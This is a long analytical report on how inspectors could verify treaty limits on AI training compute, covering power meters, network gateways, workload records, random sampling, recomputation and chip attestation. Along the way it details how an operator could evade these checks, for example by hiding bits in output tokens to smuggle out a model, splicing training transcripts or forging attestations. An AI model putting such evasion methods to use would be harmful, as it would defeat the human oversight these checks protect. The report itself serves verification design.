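A rhythm indicates what kind of work the chips are doing but not how much. Total energy is only a rough guide to the amount, because the energy per operation varies with the number format and with the numbers themselves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports values from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in tests on an NVIDIA A100.

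An operator can exploit this by doing the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the saved energy on hidden work. The total still looks honest. The most that could escape the meter is

hidden work ≤ (declared work × spread in its energy per operation + spread in overhead energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation

The overhead is what the chip draws apart from its calculations. Suppose inspectors know that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The operator's best choice is for declared work to fill 42% of the chip's capacity. A hidden operation costs as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead adds 0.26:

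0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. This is a worst case, and operators may not be able to reach it. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41%. The same share across the whole inference center would pass 10²³ FLOP in about 17 hours.

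The bound falls to 34% if inspectors can rerun the declared work and measure its energy themselves. To do this, they need to know what the work was and the chip's clock speed, but no available method can yet verify the clock speed from outside. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead, the bound falls to 5.9%. Even then, the center could pass the limit in about five days. These results come from single chips, and nobody has worked out the bound for a facility, but a power meter on its own looks like a poor way to enforce limits as low as those in the MIRI draft.

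### Copying traffic inside the cluster

Network taps can provide more direct evidence, because training sends gradients between groups of chips and inference does not. To put taps between individual chips, manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware that carries around a terabyte per second. Links between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes per second, and the equipment is easier to modify. Even there, a tap that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps to keep only random samples.

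Inspectors would then have to work out from the samples which program had run, a problem that Baker and colleagues call unsolved. Scher and Thiergart note that both training and inference split their work among a server's chips, so traffic inside one server may not help much to tell the two apart. If the operator encrypts the links, the copies are useless without the keys. The host state also has to trust that the tap does not send its secrets abroad, so both sides would need to examine the device.

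### Fingerprints at the outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, proposes placing the tap at the edge of the data center instead. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway there, normally after the operator has removed the encryption used on the internet. The gateway captures the full content of each message, such as a user's prompt or the model's answer.

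The gateway sends inspectors only a hash of each batch of messages, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the batch. The hash serves as a commitment, a fixed record of what the operator sent and received that doesn't disclose the content. The operator stores the original messages. Inspectors can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which the operator can't produce if it has edited or deleted any of it. The data would go to a secure facility to be checked by recomputation.

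Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibers, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. The gateway also rewrites unused fields in the messages and sends them on a fixed schedule, to remove ways an operator could hide information.

Storage is affordable. The proposal estimates that 100,000 GPUs would need at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. At the same ratio, the inference center would need about 52 petabytes a year, on drives costing under €1 million.

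The gateway captures no traffic that stays inside the building, so the second hall could train all month without producing an unusual message at the outside link. The design is meant to stop the results from getting out, on the reasoning that a model is of limited use if nobody can remove it or receive its answers. Some channels would remain. Inference is not perfectly repeatable, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each output token as apparently random variation. If the center's 4,096 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, that would come to about 0.8 megabits per second. At that rate, the operator could send out a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision in 16 days. This assumes that the center runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer. More repeatable inference software could narrow the channel. The proposal does not limit hidden incoming messages,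 so training data could arrive among ordinary prompts.

The gateway is also useless if data can leave the building another way, such as through a radio transmitter or a signal on the power line. Inspectors would have to physically search the building for these channels repeatedly. The gateway is still a design, but its developers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

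## What workload records add, and how they are checked

With the job scheduler's list, inspectors could look up what a chip was supposed to be doing when a power sensor raised an alarm. They could also compare the two halls of the inference center, since the list would have an entry for whatever ran in the second one. But the operator writes the list, and an operator who is secretly training a model won't label the job as training. Workload records help only if inspectors can check them against something the operator can't change.

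### What a scheduler record holds

The table shows an invented entry for a job in the second hall, with fields typical of schedulers such as Slurm.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 48213 |
| Name | chat-serving-b |
| Account | production-inference |
| Submitted | 2 March, 07:58 |
| Started | 2 March, 08:00 |
| Ended | 3 March, 18:30 |
| Servers | b001 to b256 |
| Chips | 2,048 |
| Final state | Completed |

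The job occupied 2,048 chips for 34.5 hours, or about 70,700 chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that is just enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Only the name and the account suggest that the job was inference, and the operator's staff chose both. If they had trained a model under the same name, the scheduler would have stored an identical entry. The length might make an inspector curious, because a chat service normally runs for weeks without a break. But the operator could easily register one serving job for the whole month, and that single entry would cover everything the hall did.

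Data centers also hold other records that people sometimes confuse with the job list:

- Chip telemetry consists of frequent readings of power, utilization, memory use, clock speed and temperature.
- Billing data give the chip-hours that each customer used.
- Training logs track the progress of a run, such as the number of steps, the tokens processed and the model's error.
- Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's parameters from partway through training, which let a run restart after a failure.

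Cloud providers already record who rented which chips and for how long, because they charge for that time. Baker and colleagues call the chip-hour the industry's standard billing metric. Providers also collect telemetry to find failing equipment. Training logs and checkpoints usually belong to the customer, and a provider that rents out whole servers may not see the customer's job scheduler. A company that runs its own data center has all these records, but it has no outside customers whose invoices could be checked against them.

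Telemetry is better evidence than a job name of what kind of work the chips did. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a language model used telemetry to judge whether chips were training a model and how large that model was. But a dishonest operator could fake telemetry as easily as a job name. Someone else can use two successive checkpoints, and the data used between them, to repeat that part of the training and see whether the result is the same.

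### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can use the job list as one side of a balance sheet. The other side is the number of chips, which they can count for themselves. This is compute accounting:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − verified work − verified idle time

The inference center's 4,096 chips provide 2.95 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 2.3 million chip-hours of inference and 500,000 of idle time in that month, about 150,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the total, remain unaccounted for. That is too little for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but enough to exceed the post-training limit twice.

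The size of a run in chip-hours depends on how efficiently the chips work. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization:

10²⁴ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

| Run | Precision and utilization | Chip-hours | Share of a month | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16-bit, 40% | 700,000 | 24% | 2% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8-bit, 50% | 280,000 | 9.5% | 0.8% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 16-bit, 40% | 70,000 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
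| 10²³ FLOP | 8-bit, 50% | 28,000 | 1% | 0.08% |

The monthly figures are less reassuring than they look, because an operator can spread a run over several months by saving a checkpoint and continuing later. An operator that trained a little every month would leave only 2% of each month's chip-hours unexplained and still reach 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained hours across months.

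To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a year, verified records must cover more than 98% of the chip-hours, or 99.2% if the operator can train efficiently in 8-bit. For the post-training limit, the figures are 99.8% and 99.92%. Small gaps add up over several years, so no fixed percentage is enough indefinitely. The MIRI draft might offer a more practical standard. It lets anyone run 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which is 0.4% of this center. If inspectors could explain 99.6% of the chip-hours, the gap would give the operator no more computing than it could legally run unmonitored elsewhere. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same allowance would be 0.016%.

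*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay on verifying inference, sets a lower standard. It says verification would have to meet at least one of three conditions to slow training substantially. One is to account for more than 95% of computation. At the inference center, the remaining 5% equals about 205 chips, which could pass 10²³ FLOP in two weeks. Although slowing large training runs is easier than enforcing the MIRI limits, the essay's author knew of no prototype that met any of the three conditions.

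### How much work fits in a chip-hour

Inspectors might confirm that the center answered 10 million prompts, but they would then have to decide how many chip-hours those answers needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

One way is to assume that the operator works efficiently, and to credit it only with the time an efficient operator would need:

chip-hours credited = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficient utilization)

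The result depends heavily on the utilization inspectors assume. If they assume 40% and the operator's engineers have secretly reached 44%, the declared work takes only 91% of the time credited for it. The other 9% is about 3.3 million chip-hours a year, enough for more than four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could assume a higher utilization to be safe, but then an honest operator with ordinary software could not explain all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. They also note that a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the software. With an estimate this uncertain, inspectors are unlikely to find a gap of 1% or less.

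Inspectors can also check the records by estimating the total number of operations from power measurements and comparing it with the declared work. If the tightest bound from Kimpson and colleagues, 5.9%, applied to the whole center, about seven undeclared runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year could still go undetected.

The remaining way is to count a chip-hour as explained only if the chip's power use or network traffic fits a job that inspectors have verified. Kimpson's single-chip monitor is an early example. This method avoids converting energy into operations, but the operator might fit a job into fewer hours without changing its pattern. Baker and colleagues list that attack as one researchers still need to assess. They suggest combining this method with the efficiency estimate, since raising utilization might also change the power pattern.

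Idle time is easier to check. A meter on each server's supply can show that the server drew little power, and inspectors can seal the breakers of servers that the operator doesn't need.

### Checking records that the operator wrote

The main objection to relying on workload records is that they come from the party under suspicion. The operator of the second hall could label its training run as inference, or omit the job and report the chips as idle. It could claim that a permitted job ran twice when it ran once. If it learned which records inspectors wanted to see, it could rewrite them before the inspection. No single check deals with all of these deceptions, but a combination of checks might.

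Commitments prevent the operator from rewriting its records unnoticed. The operator could divide its declared work into segments of one chip-hour and store the inputs, outputs, model version and settings for each. Within the hour, it would send inspectors a hash of that file, which, like the hashes from the network gateway, would expose any later change without disclosing the contents. The operator could still commit to a false record, but it would have to do so before knowing which segments inspectors will choose or what tests they will use. Cankaya points out that inspectors can also return to old commitments with better software, so a false record has to pass future tests as well as present ones.

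Inspectors then choose segments at random. If a share *f* of the segments is false, one random segment is true with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that *n* random segments are all true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so inspectors find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2% of the center's year. If the operator hid the run under false entries, 2% of the committed segments would be false, and 149 samples would be enough:

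1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

| Hidden run over a year | False share | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, 16-bit at 40% | 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, 8-bit at 50% | 0.8% | 373 | 574 |
| 10²³ FLOP, 16-bit at 40% | 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 10²³ FLOP, 8-bit at 50% | 0.08% | 3,744 | 5,755 |

One eight-chip server working at the same speed could repeat 1,497 chip-hours in only about eight days. Cankaya emphasizes that the number of samples doesn't grow with the amount of monitored computing, which is true if the aim is to keep the false share below some level. But the MIRI limits are absolute amounts, and a run of a given size is a smaller share of a bigger site's work, so it takes more samples to catch. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 16-bit run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be only 0.08% of the year's work, and inspectors would need 3,744 samples instead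 of 149.

The third step is recomputation. The operator supplies the stored file for each chosen segment, inspectors check it against the hash, and a trusted cluster (a small facility that both sides have secured) runs the work again. To check inference, the cluster gives the same prompts to the same model. To check training, it starts from one checkpoint, processes the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues note that many non-AI programs can be checked in a similar way, for example by rerunning a physics simulation from one saved state to the next.

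A scheduler entry doesn't contain enough information to repeat inference exactly. According to Cankaya, that requires the type of chip, the exact parameters, the way the operator split the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is how many requests a chip processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so little extra logging is needed. However, the parameters and prompts are among the operator's most closely guarded secrets. If an agreement grants access to "workload records" but means only the job list, inspectors won't be able to check that list.

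The last step compares the committed work with the number of chips and the sensor readings. Inspectors need this comparison as well as sampling, because sampling can test only the work on the list, and an operator who left out a training run would pass every sample. The missing run would show up in the comparison as unexplained chip-hours, unless the operator filled the gap with false segments, which sampling can catch. The comparison is currently the weakest step because work is hard to convert into chip-hours.

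### When 149 samples are not enough

The calculation assumes that every false segment fails its check. If a false segment has only a 50% chance of failing, inspectors need 299 samples for a 95% chance of detecting one, and if it has a 10% chance, they need 1,497. A skilled cheater would try to lower the chance of failing rather than hope to avoid the sample.

Baker and colleagues describe one such attack, in which the operator joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as a single run. Each piece is genuine and reproduces correctly, so the only errors are at the joins. If a record of 10,000 segments had three bad joins, inspectors would have to check about 6,300 segments for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Simple tests on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the parameters, work better.

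Inspectors must also choose the samples unpredictably, and only after the operator has committed. The segments should represent equal amounts of computing, or inspectors should choose large ones more often. Otherwise an operator could put a whole training run into a few huge segments.

Honest segments also have to pass. Suppose software faults made 0.1% of honest segments fail. Inspectors who checked 149 of them would see at least one failure 14% of the time, and those who checked 1,497 would see one 78% of the time. Cankaya worries that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but that if they get used to faults, a cheater can pass off a real violation as another fault. The proposed answer is to measure typical faults before the system goes into use and agree in advance on how to investigate a failure. Inspectors could, for instance, respond to one failure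 by drawing several hundred more samples from the same job. No one has yet worked out such a procedure in detail.

### From memory snapshots to network hashes

Much of this goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed a scheme for verifying rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme has four main steps:

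1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives inspectors hashes of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes.
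4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those parameters, and a trusted cluster reruns parts of it.

The scheme relies on a chip holding millions or billions of parameters, whose values depend on everything the model has processed so far. Finding a different, innocent training history that ends in the same values would be very hard.

Shavit calculates how many chips to inspect using the same logic as the sampling formula, with chips in place of segments. The share *f* becomes the run's share of the year's chip-days, multiplied by the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in a month, which is about 95% if chips save one every ten days on average. Shavit assumes the chips run at full speed and aims for a 90% chance of detection. For the inference center, which has 4,096 chips, this gives about 310 chip inspections a year under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP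 and about 3,100 under a limit of 10²³ FLOP. Snapshots saved before a run reaches the limit can't prove a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

Larger runs appear easier to catch. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number of inspections rises roughly in proportion as the limit falls, so the MIRI limits, which are 10 and 100 times lower, would require roughly 10 and 100 times as many.

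Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve, and two have proved difficult. The first is that the snapshots depend on firmware that inspectors can trust, and many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. The second is proving that a transcript is the original. Researchers soon found ways to fake the records used in proof of learning, an earlier method that also reran training between checkpoints. A state would be harder to stop than the cheaters that method was designed to catch, because it has the true transcript to work from and might be willing to spend more on the fake than on the training itself.

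Baker and colleagues took up both problems in 2025. They treat features built into the chip as only one of several layers of verification, and suggest external sensors and network taps for chips that inspectors can't trust. They extend recomputation from training to inference and other work, and collect tests that make a fake transcript harder to produce. Inspectors can require random starting parameters and a random order for the training data, so the operator can't choose them to get a result it wants. They can also check whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it has just processed, as real checkpoints tend to do. Experiments in 2023 supported some of these tests, but Baker and colleagues describe the experiments as limited, and a new attack could still defeat the tests.

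An operator can also submit deceptive code. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that only copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. The operator could also add calculations it never ran, so that inspectors credit it with extra chip-hours. Inspectors can look for duplicate jobs and odd code structure, but Baker and colleagues consider this padding harder to counter than any other way of inflating a record.

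### The 2026 system overview

Cankaya's design from 2026 doesn't need trustworthy firmware on the AI chips. It watches network traffic instead of memory, and it is easiest to apply to inference. The inference center would divide its chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred each, and every pod would have a single monitored link to the outside. A tap on each link would work much like the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, sending inspectors only hashes while the operator stores the traffic. Cankaya adds a way to check what the traffic was:

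1. The operator writes a manifest, which matches ranges of hashes to objects such as a prompt and its answer.
2. Inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Computers in a sealed room inside the data center check the traffic against the hashes, run the request again and confirm that the model is a permitted one.
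4. If the computers trusted by each side reach the same verdict, that verdict leaves the room and nothing else does.

An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. If rerunning the workload gives a different answer from the one the operator claimed, the two sides investigate. The computer that does the rerun never receives the claimed answer, so even compromised hardware can't simply copy it.

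The manifest is a much more detailed workload record than a job list, with an entry for each request instead of each job. Inspectors compare it with hashes from a device that the operator doesn't control. The name "chat-serving-b" would no longer matter, because the operator of the second hall would have to produce actual prompts and answers.

Like the gateway, the taps miss training that stays inside a pod, and a pod of 256 chips could pass 10²³ FLOP in about 11 days. Cankaya suggests comparing the work a pod delivered with what its hardware could have done (compute accounting) and wiping its memory. In a wipe, inspectors fill the pod's memory with random data and then request random pieces. If the pod returns them correctly and fast enough, its memory had no room left for a hidden model.

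It is unclear how often inspectors would have to wipe a pod's memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists memory wipes every few minutes as another of its three conditions. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes, and its disks hours, so a pod on that schedule would have no time for other work. A daily wipe might be enough for the MIRI limits. In 24 hours at 40% utilization, 256 chips perform about 9 × 10²¹ operations, which is below even the draft's reporting threshold. But a daily wipe only works if the operator can't move the half-trained model out of the pod beforehand and back in afterward.

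Sites with a permit to train would be harder to check, because either the monitored area would have to include every chip in the training run or the taps would have to handle the very fast links between chips.

### What engineers have built so far

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Scheduler, billing and telemetry records | In ordinary use |
| Copying and time-stamping network traffic | In ordinary use outside AI; Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt used 60 devices for its exchange network |
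| Exact repetition of inference | Demonstrated by Cankaya on a model with 4 billion parameters |
| Tests for faked training transcripts | Limited experiments |
| Memory wiping | First experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company |
| Taps, manifest and sealed room working together | Design only |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same pattern across a wider range of methods, including cloud metadata and proof of training. Methods ready for use have limited value for a treaty, while most of the methods best suited to one still need research. In a later note, Cankaya calls the published design outdated because zero-knowledge proofs (which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it) now look usable sooner than expected and might replace the sealed room.

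### Work that inspectors cannot repeat

Recomputation is simplest if the same work always gives the same result. AI chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a language model, this can occasionally change a word, and then everything after it. Cankaya's demonstration dealt with this by imitating the chip's order of additions in software. It was a proof of concept that covered inference on one fairly small model.

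Operators would have to avoid software that lets parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Inspectors could instead accept results that are close enough, but a cheater could then exploit the permitted difference.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check, because the operator can't commit in advance to data that the model will generate during the run, and can't randomize the data order either. Shavit leaves this problem partly open, as do Baker and colleagues. The gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, the stage with the strictest limit in the MIRI draft. Non-AI programs that inspectors can't repeat are less of a worry. Baker and colleagues suggest moving them to other kinds of chips, where they would not complicate the accounting.

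### Permitted work with a banned purpose

A perfect match shows only that the declared model produced the declared output. Suppose a customer of the inference center asks a permitted model for 10 million worked solutions, then uses them to train a forbidden model somewhere else. The requests are genuine, the recomputed outputs match and all chip-hours are accounted for, so these checks would not reveal the forbidden training.

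To catch this, inspectors would have to consider what the work was for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests several such checks for a ban on certain research, including automatically screening prompts and answers and reviewing training code for new methods. Inspectors could also test training data for AI-written text if the rules limited its use. All of these checks depend on the content of the records, not just on hashes and chip-hours, and they require judgment, so they will produce more disputes than a comparison of two numbers. Inspectors could skip most of them for a rule that only limits the size of training runs, but the MIRI draft's exceptions for medical and other approved models would make some of them necessary.

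### Chips outside the declaration

Sampling doesn't help with undeclared chips, because *f* is a share of declared work. Shavit similarly points out that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that any such system can detect.

Hidden chips could also make a declared site's records misleading. An operator could answer its customers' prompts on undeclared chips and train on the declared ones. Recomputation would still succeed, because it shows which model produced an answer but not which chips ran it. A tap around each pod would make this harder, since answers from undeclared chips would have to enter the pod before they could leave it, and the operator would have to explain that incoming traffic too.

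## What configurations and firmware reveal about the chips and the records

Inspectors who doubt a workload record can examine the machines that produced it. The cluster's configuration shows what its operator has set it up to do, including which links are active and who may submit jobs. The firmware determines whether the devices report their activity accurately and whether the limits in the configuration hold. A government could give inspectors access to one but not the other, since the settings belong to the operator and most of the firmware belongs to the companies that made the devices.

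### Checking the job in the second hall

According to the scheduler, job 48213 used 2,048 chips in the second hall to answer users' questions. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, so that one eight-chip server can hold it. The hall then runs 256 copies, one per server, and the copies don't need to exchange data.

Inspectors might find that the network settings isolate the servers from each other and that only the chat service's staff may submit jobs. Both settings fit the record. If the isolation is real, it nearly rules out training beyond the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, because eight H100s working alone would need a year to reach it. But the settings might instead join all 256 servers into one group with fast links and allow a research team to submit jobs. An honest operator might keep such a setup for convenience, so it doesn't prove that the job was training,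 but it would be a good reason to choose this job for recomputation.

Configurations are easy to change. An administrator could connect isolated servers on Friday evening, train a model on them for 34 hours and isolate them again before Monday. Inspectors therefore need the history of changes as well as the current settings. The operator could commit to each change with a hash, as it would for its workload records.

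The settings are also only instructions to the devices, and altered firmware in a network switch could list a link as closed while still passing data over it. The telemetry on power and utilization also depends on firmware, on both the chip and the server's management controller. If inspectors confirmed that every device in the second hall ran approved firmware, telemetry typical of inference would support the record. If they instead found an unknown version there and approved firmware in the first hall, they would have reason to distrust all the telemetry from the second hall.

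### Three levels of access to firmware

| Level | What inspectors do | What they can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read the program as its engineers wrote it | What the firmware would do, if reviewers understand it | Whether the devices run this program |
| Installed version | Compare the code on a device with an approved version | Whether the device holds the approved code | Whether the approved code is harmless |
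| Attestation | Request a signed statement from the device | Which firmware the device loaded when it started | Whether the keys and hardware behind the statement are sound |

Source code alone proves little about a device, because the operator may have installed something else. Disclosing the code could also help attackers find weaknesses. To check the installed version, inspectors can ask the device for a copy, but the firmware handles that request, so altered firmware could return a clean copy. Baker and colleagues suggest taking some chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the first code to run. This destroys the chips, so inspectors could do it only to a small sample. Attestation is the only one of these checks that inspectors could repeat daily on thousands of devices.

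### Huawei's source code in Britain

Britain has tried to match source code to the software installed in its telephone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British networks. Huawei owned the center, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and they could read the source code. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the work.

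The staff wanted to compile the source code themselves and show that the result was equivalent to the program Huawei had released, which is called binary equivalence. More than eight years after the center opened, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) still could not be confident that the code the center's staff had read was the code running in British networks. The staff had managed a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could deploy that version. Three more pilot products were late.

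Huawei's build process was the cause. The computers that compiled the software still held code from earlier builds. Some of the tools could produce different programs from the same source, and some components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC had first demanded better control of the build process in 2010. It attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

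The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later reported that the center had verified eight product builds, but each had been a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain the work. Four British operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the center had to analyze each version. The board's *Annual Report 2021* again counts eight builds for 2020, and records Huawei's commitment to provide binary equivalence for all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020, ten years after the center opened.

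Reading the code was still useful. In 2018 a staff of about 38 reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. But finding flaws does not prove what a device runs, and the board pointed out that even a perfect match would not show whether the code was well written or secure.

An AI data center may be easier to inspect because its hundreds of servers are often identical, but getting the source code would be harder. Huawei could open its own code, whereas a Chinese operator with NVIDIA chips could not hand over code it never had. Even specialists outside NVIDIA know little about how its security firmware works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct it from patents, public code and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip. An agreement that relied on firmware would need the chip makers' cooperation,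 and it should probably call for repeatable builds before source code.

### Secure boot and attestation, step by step

Many AI chips can already produce evidence about their own firmware. Gu and colleagues studied this on NVIDIA's H100 in its confidential computing mode, which isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the data center's operator can't read it. In outline, the process runs as follows:

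1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and certifies the identity that goes with it.
2. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can update.
3. This program checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each later stage goes through a similar check. This is secure boot.
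4. The chip hashes the firmware it has loaded, and combines these measurements with its secret to create an attestation key.
5. A verifier requests a report and includes a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old one. The chip returns a list of hashes of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
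7. The verifier downloads the correct hashes from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

Secure boot stops the chip from running firmware that its maker has not signed. Attestation lets someone outside the building confirm which firmware version the chip started. Neither requires the inspector to read the firmware.

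Checking a chip's identity and firmware depends on its maker. NVIDIA certifies the chip's identity, signs its firmware, supplies the correct hashes and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. The check can also depend on the company that makes the server's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in which a verifier combines the GPU's report with a statement from an Intel processor. This setup can also encrypt the links between several GPUs, which the H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested did not support.

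*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a MIRI fellowship, describes chip vendors' keys as the hardest part to accept. Anyone who holds a vendor's keys, or can certify new ones, could in principle sign a valid report for any firmware without possessing the chip. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that no American agency had obtained NVIDIA's or Intel's keys. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

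Both sides could depend less on the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the correct hashes together, by simulating a compliant startup on a computer that protects each side's secrets. The researchers also want a way to revoke signing keys, so that a chip's designer can't abuse its power to approve new firmware. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across keys from several parties, or deriving each chip's identity from tiny physical differences between chips. The last idea would require new hardware.

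### What a valid attestation leaves out

A genuine report may still omit whatever changed the chip's behavior. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which Trail of Bits, a security company, emphasized settings that the measurements did not cover. If a report's hash covers a program but not its launch options, an operator can change what the program does without changing the hash. An agreement would therefore have to list the settings that each report must include, and firmware inspection would include reviewing configurations.

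The report also describes only the moment of measurement, so an intruder who took control of the operating system after startup could replace programs without changing the original measurement. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways to show that approved firmware stayed in place, such as randomly timed requests or a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without that firmware.

The most serious problem for a treaty is that an attestation may not cover the whole machine. Cloud customers usually receive one for a single virtual machine, a part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The operator could start a second virtual machine beside it for other work and the first machine's attestation would remain true, so a treaty would still need compute accounting. Gloria Z calculates that hiding 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs would be enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in about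 100 days. At the inference center, 1% is about 41 chips, which would exceed the post-training limit in ten weeks at 40% utilization.

Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in which the chips sign a certificate for every job. Before loading work, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the model and data were. Trusted system software would check the declaration and sign the result. The chips would also keep a secure count of certificates, so that the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed, and check that neighboring chips followed the same rules. The certificates would show what work the chips were doing far more directly than a power meter could. But an operator might disguise the model or the data, and nobody has found a reliable way to recognize them.

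Attestation is one of the simpler tools, but Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes it as a patchwork across processors, GPUs and network chips, with no common standards. Without standards, negotiators can't specify in a treaty what a data center would have to prove.

### When a state holds the hardware

Companies designed these features for a customer who rents a computer and doesn't trust the software on it. That customer still relies on someone to guard the building, but under a treaty, the state under suspicion controls the building, the guards and perhaps the factory.

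In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked current Intel and AMD server processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, and could then sign false reports that passed as genuine. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running work without any of the protections.

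That attack borrowed a genuine GPU report rather than forging one. The effect on an inspection is much the same as with a forgery, because the report no longer shows which machine did the work. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors. Intel (2025) treats physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of its protections. AMD does too, and wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. This position is defensible for a company selling to cloud customers, but it leaves a treaty inspector without the most important guarantee.

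Research on attestation for AI often makes the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models, assumes that NVIDIA's hardware can be trusted. It does not cover physical attacks or swapped GPUs, which are among the first things a cheating state would try.

Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a secure place, or accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in one. Treaty inspectors could do this better than cloud customers, because they would already have cameras and seals in the building. But a state that extracted a processor's key before the inspectors arrived could keep using the key after they sealed the server. To prevent this, custody would have to begin at the factory, which rules out most machines already in use when an agreement starts.

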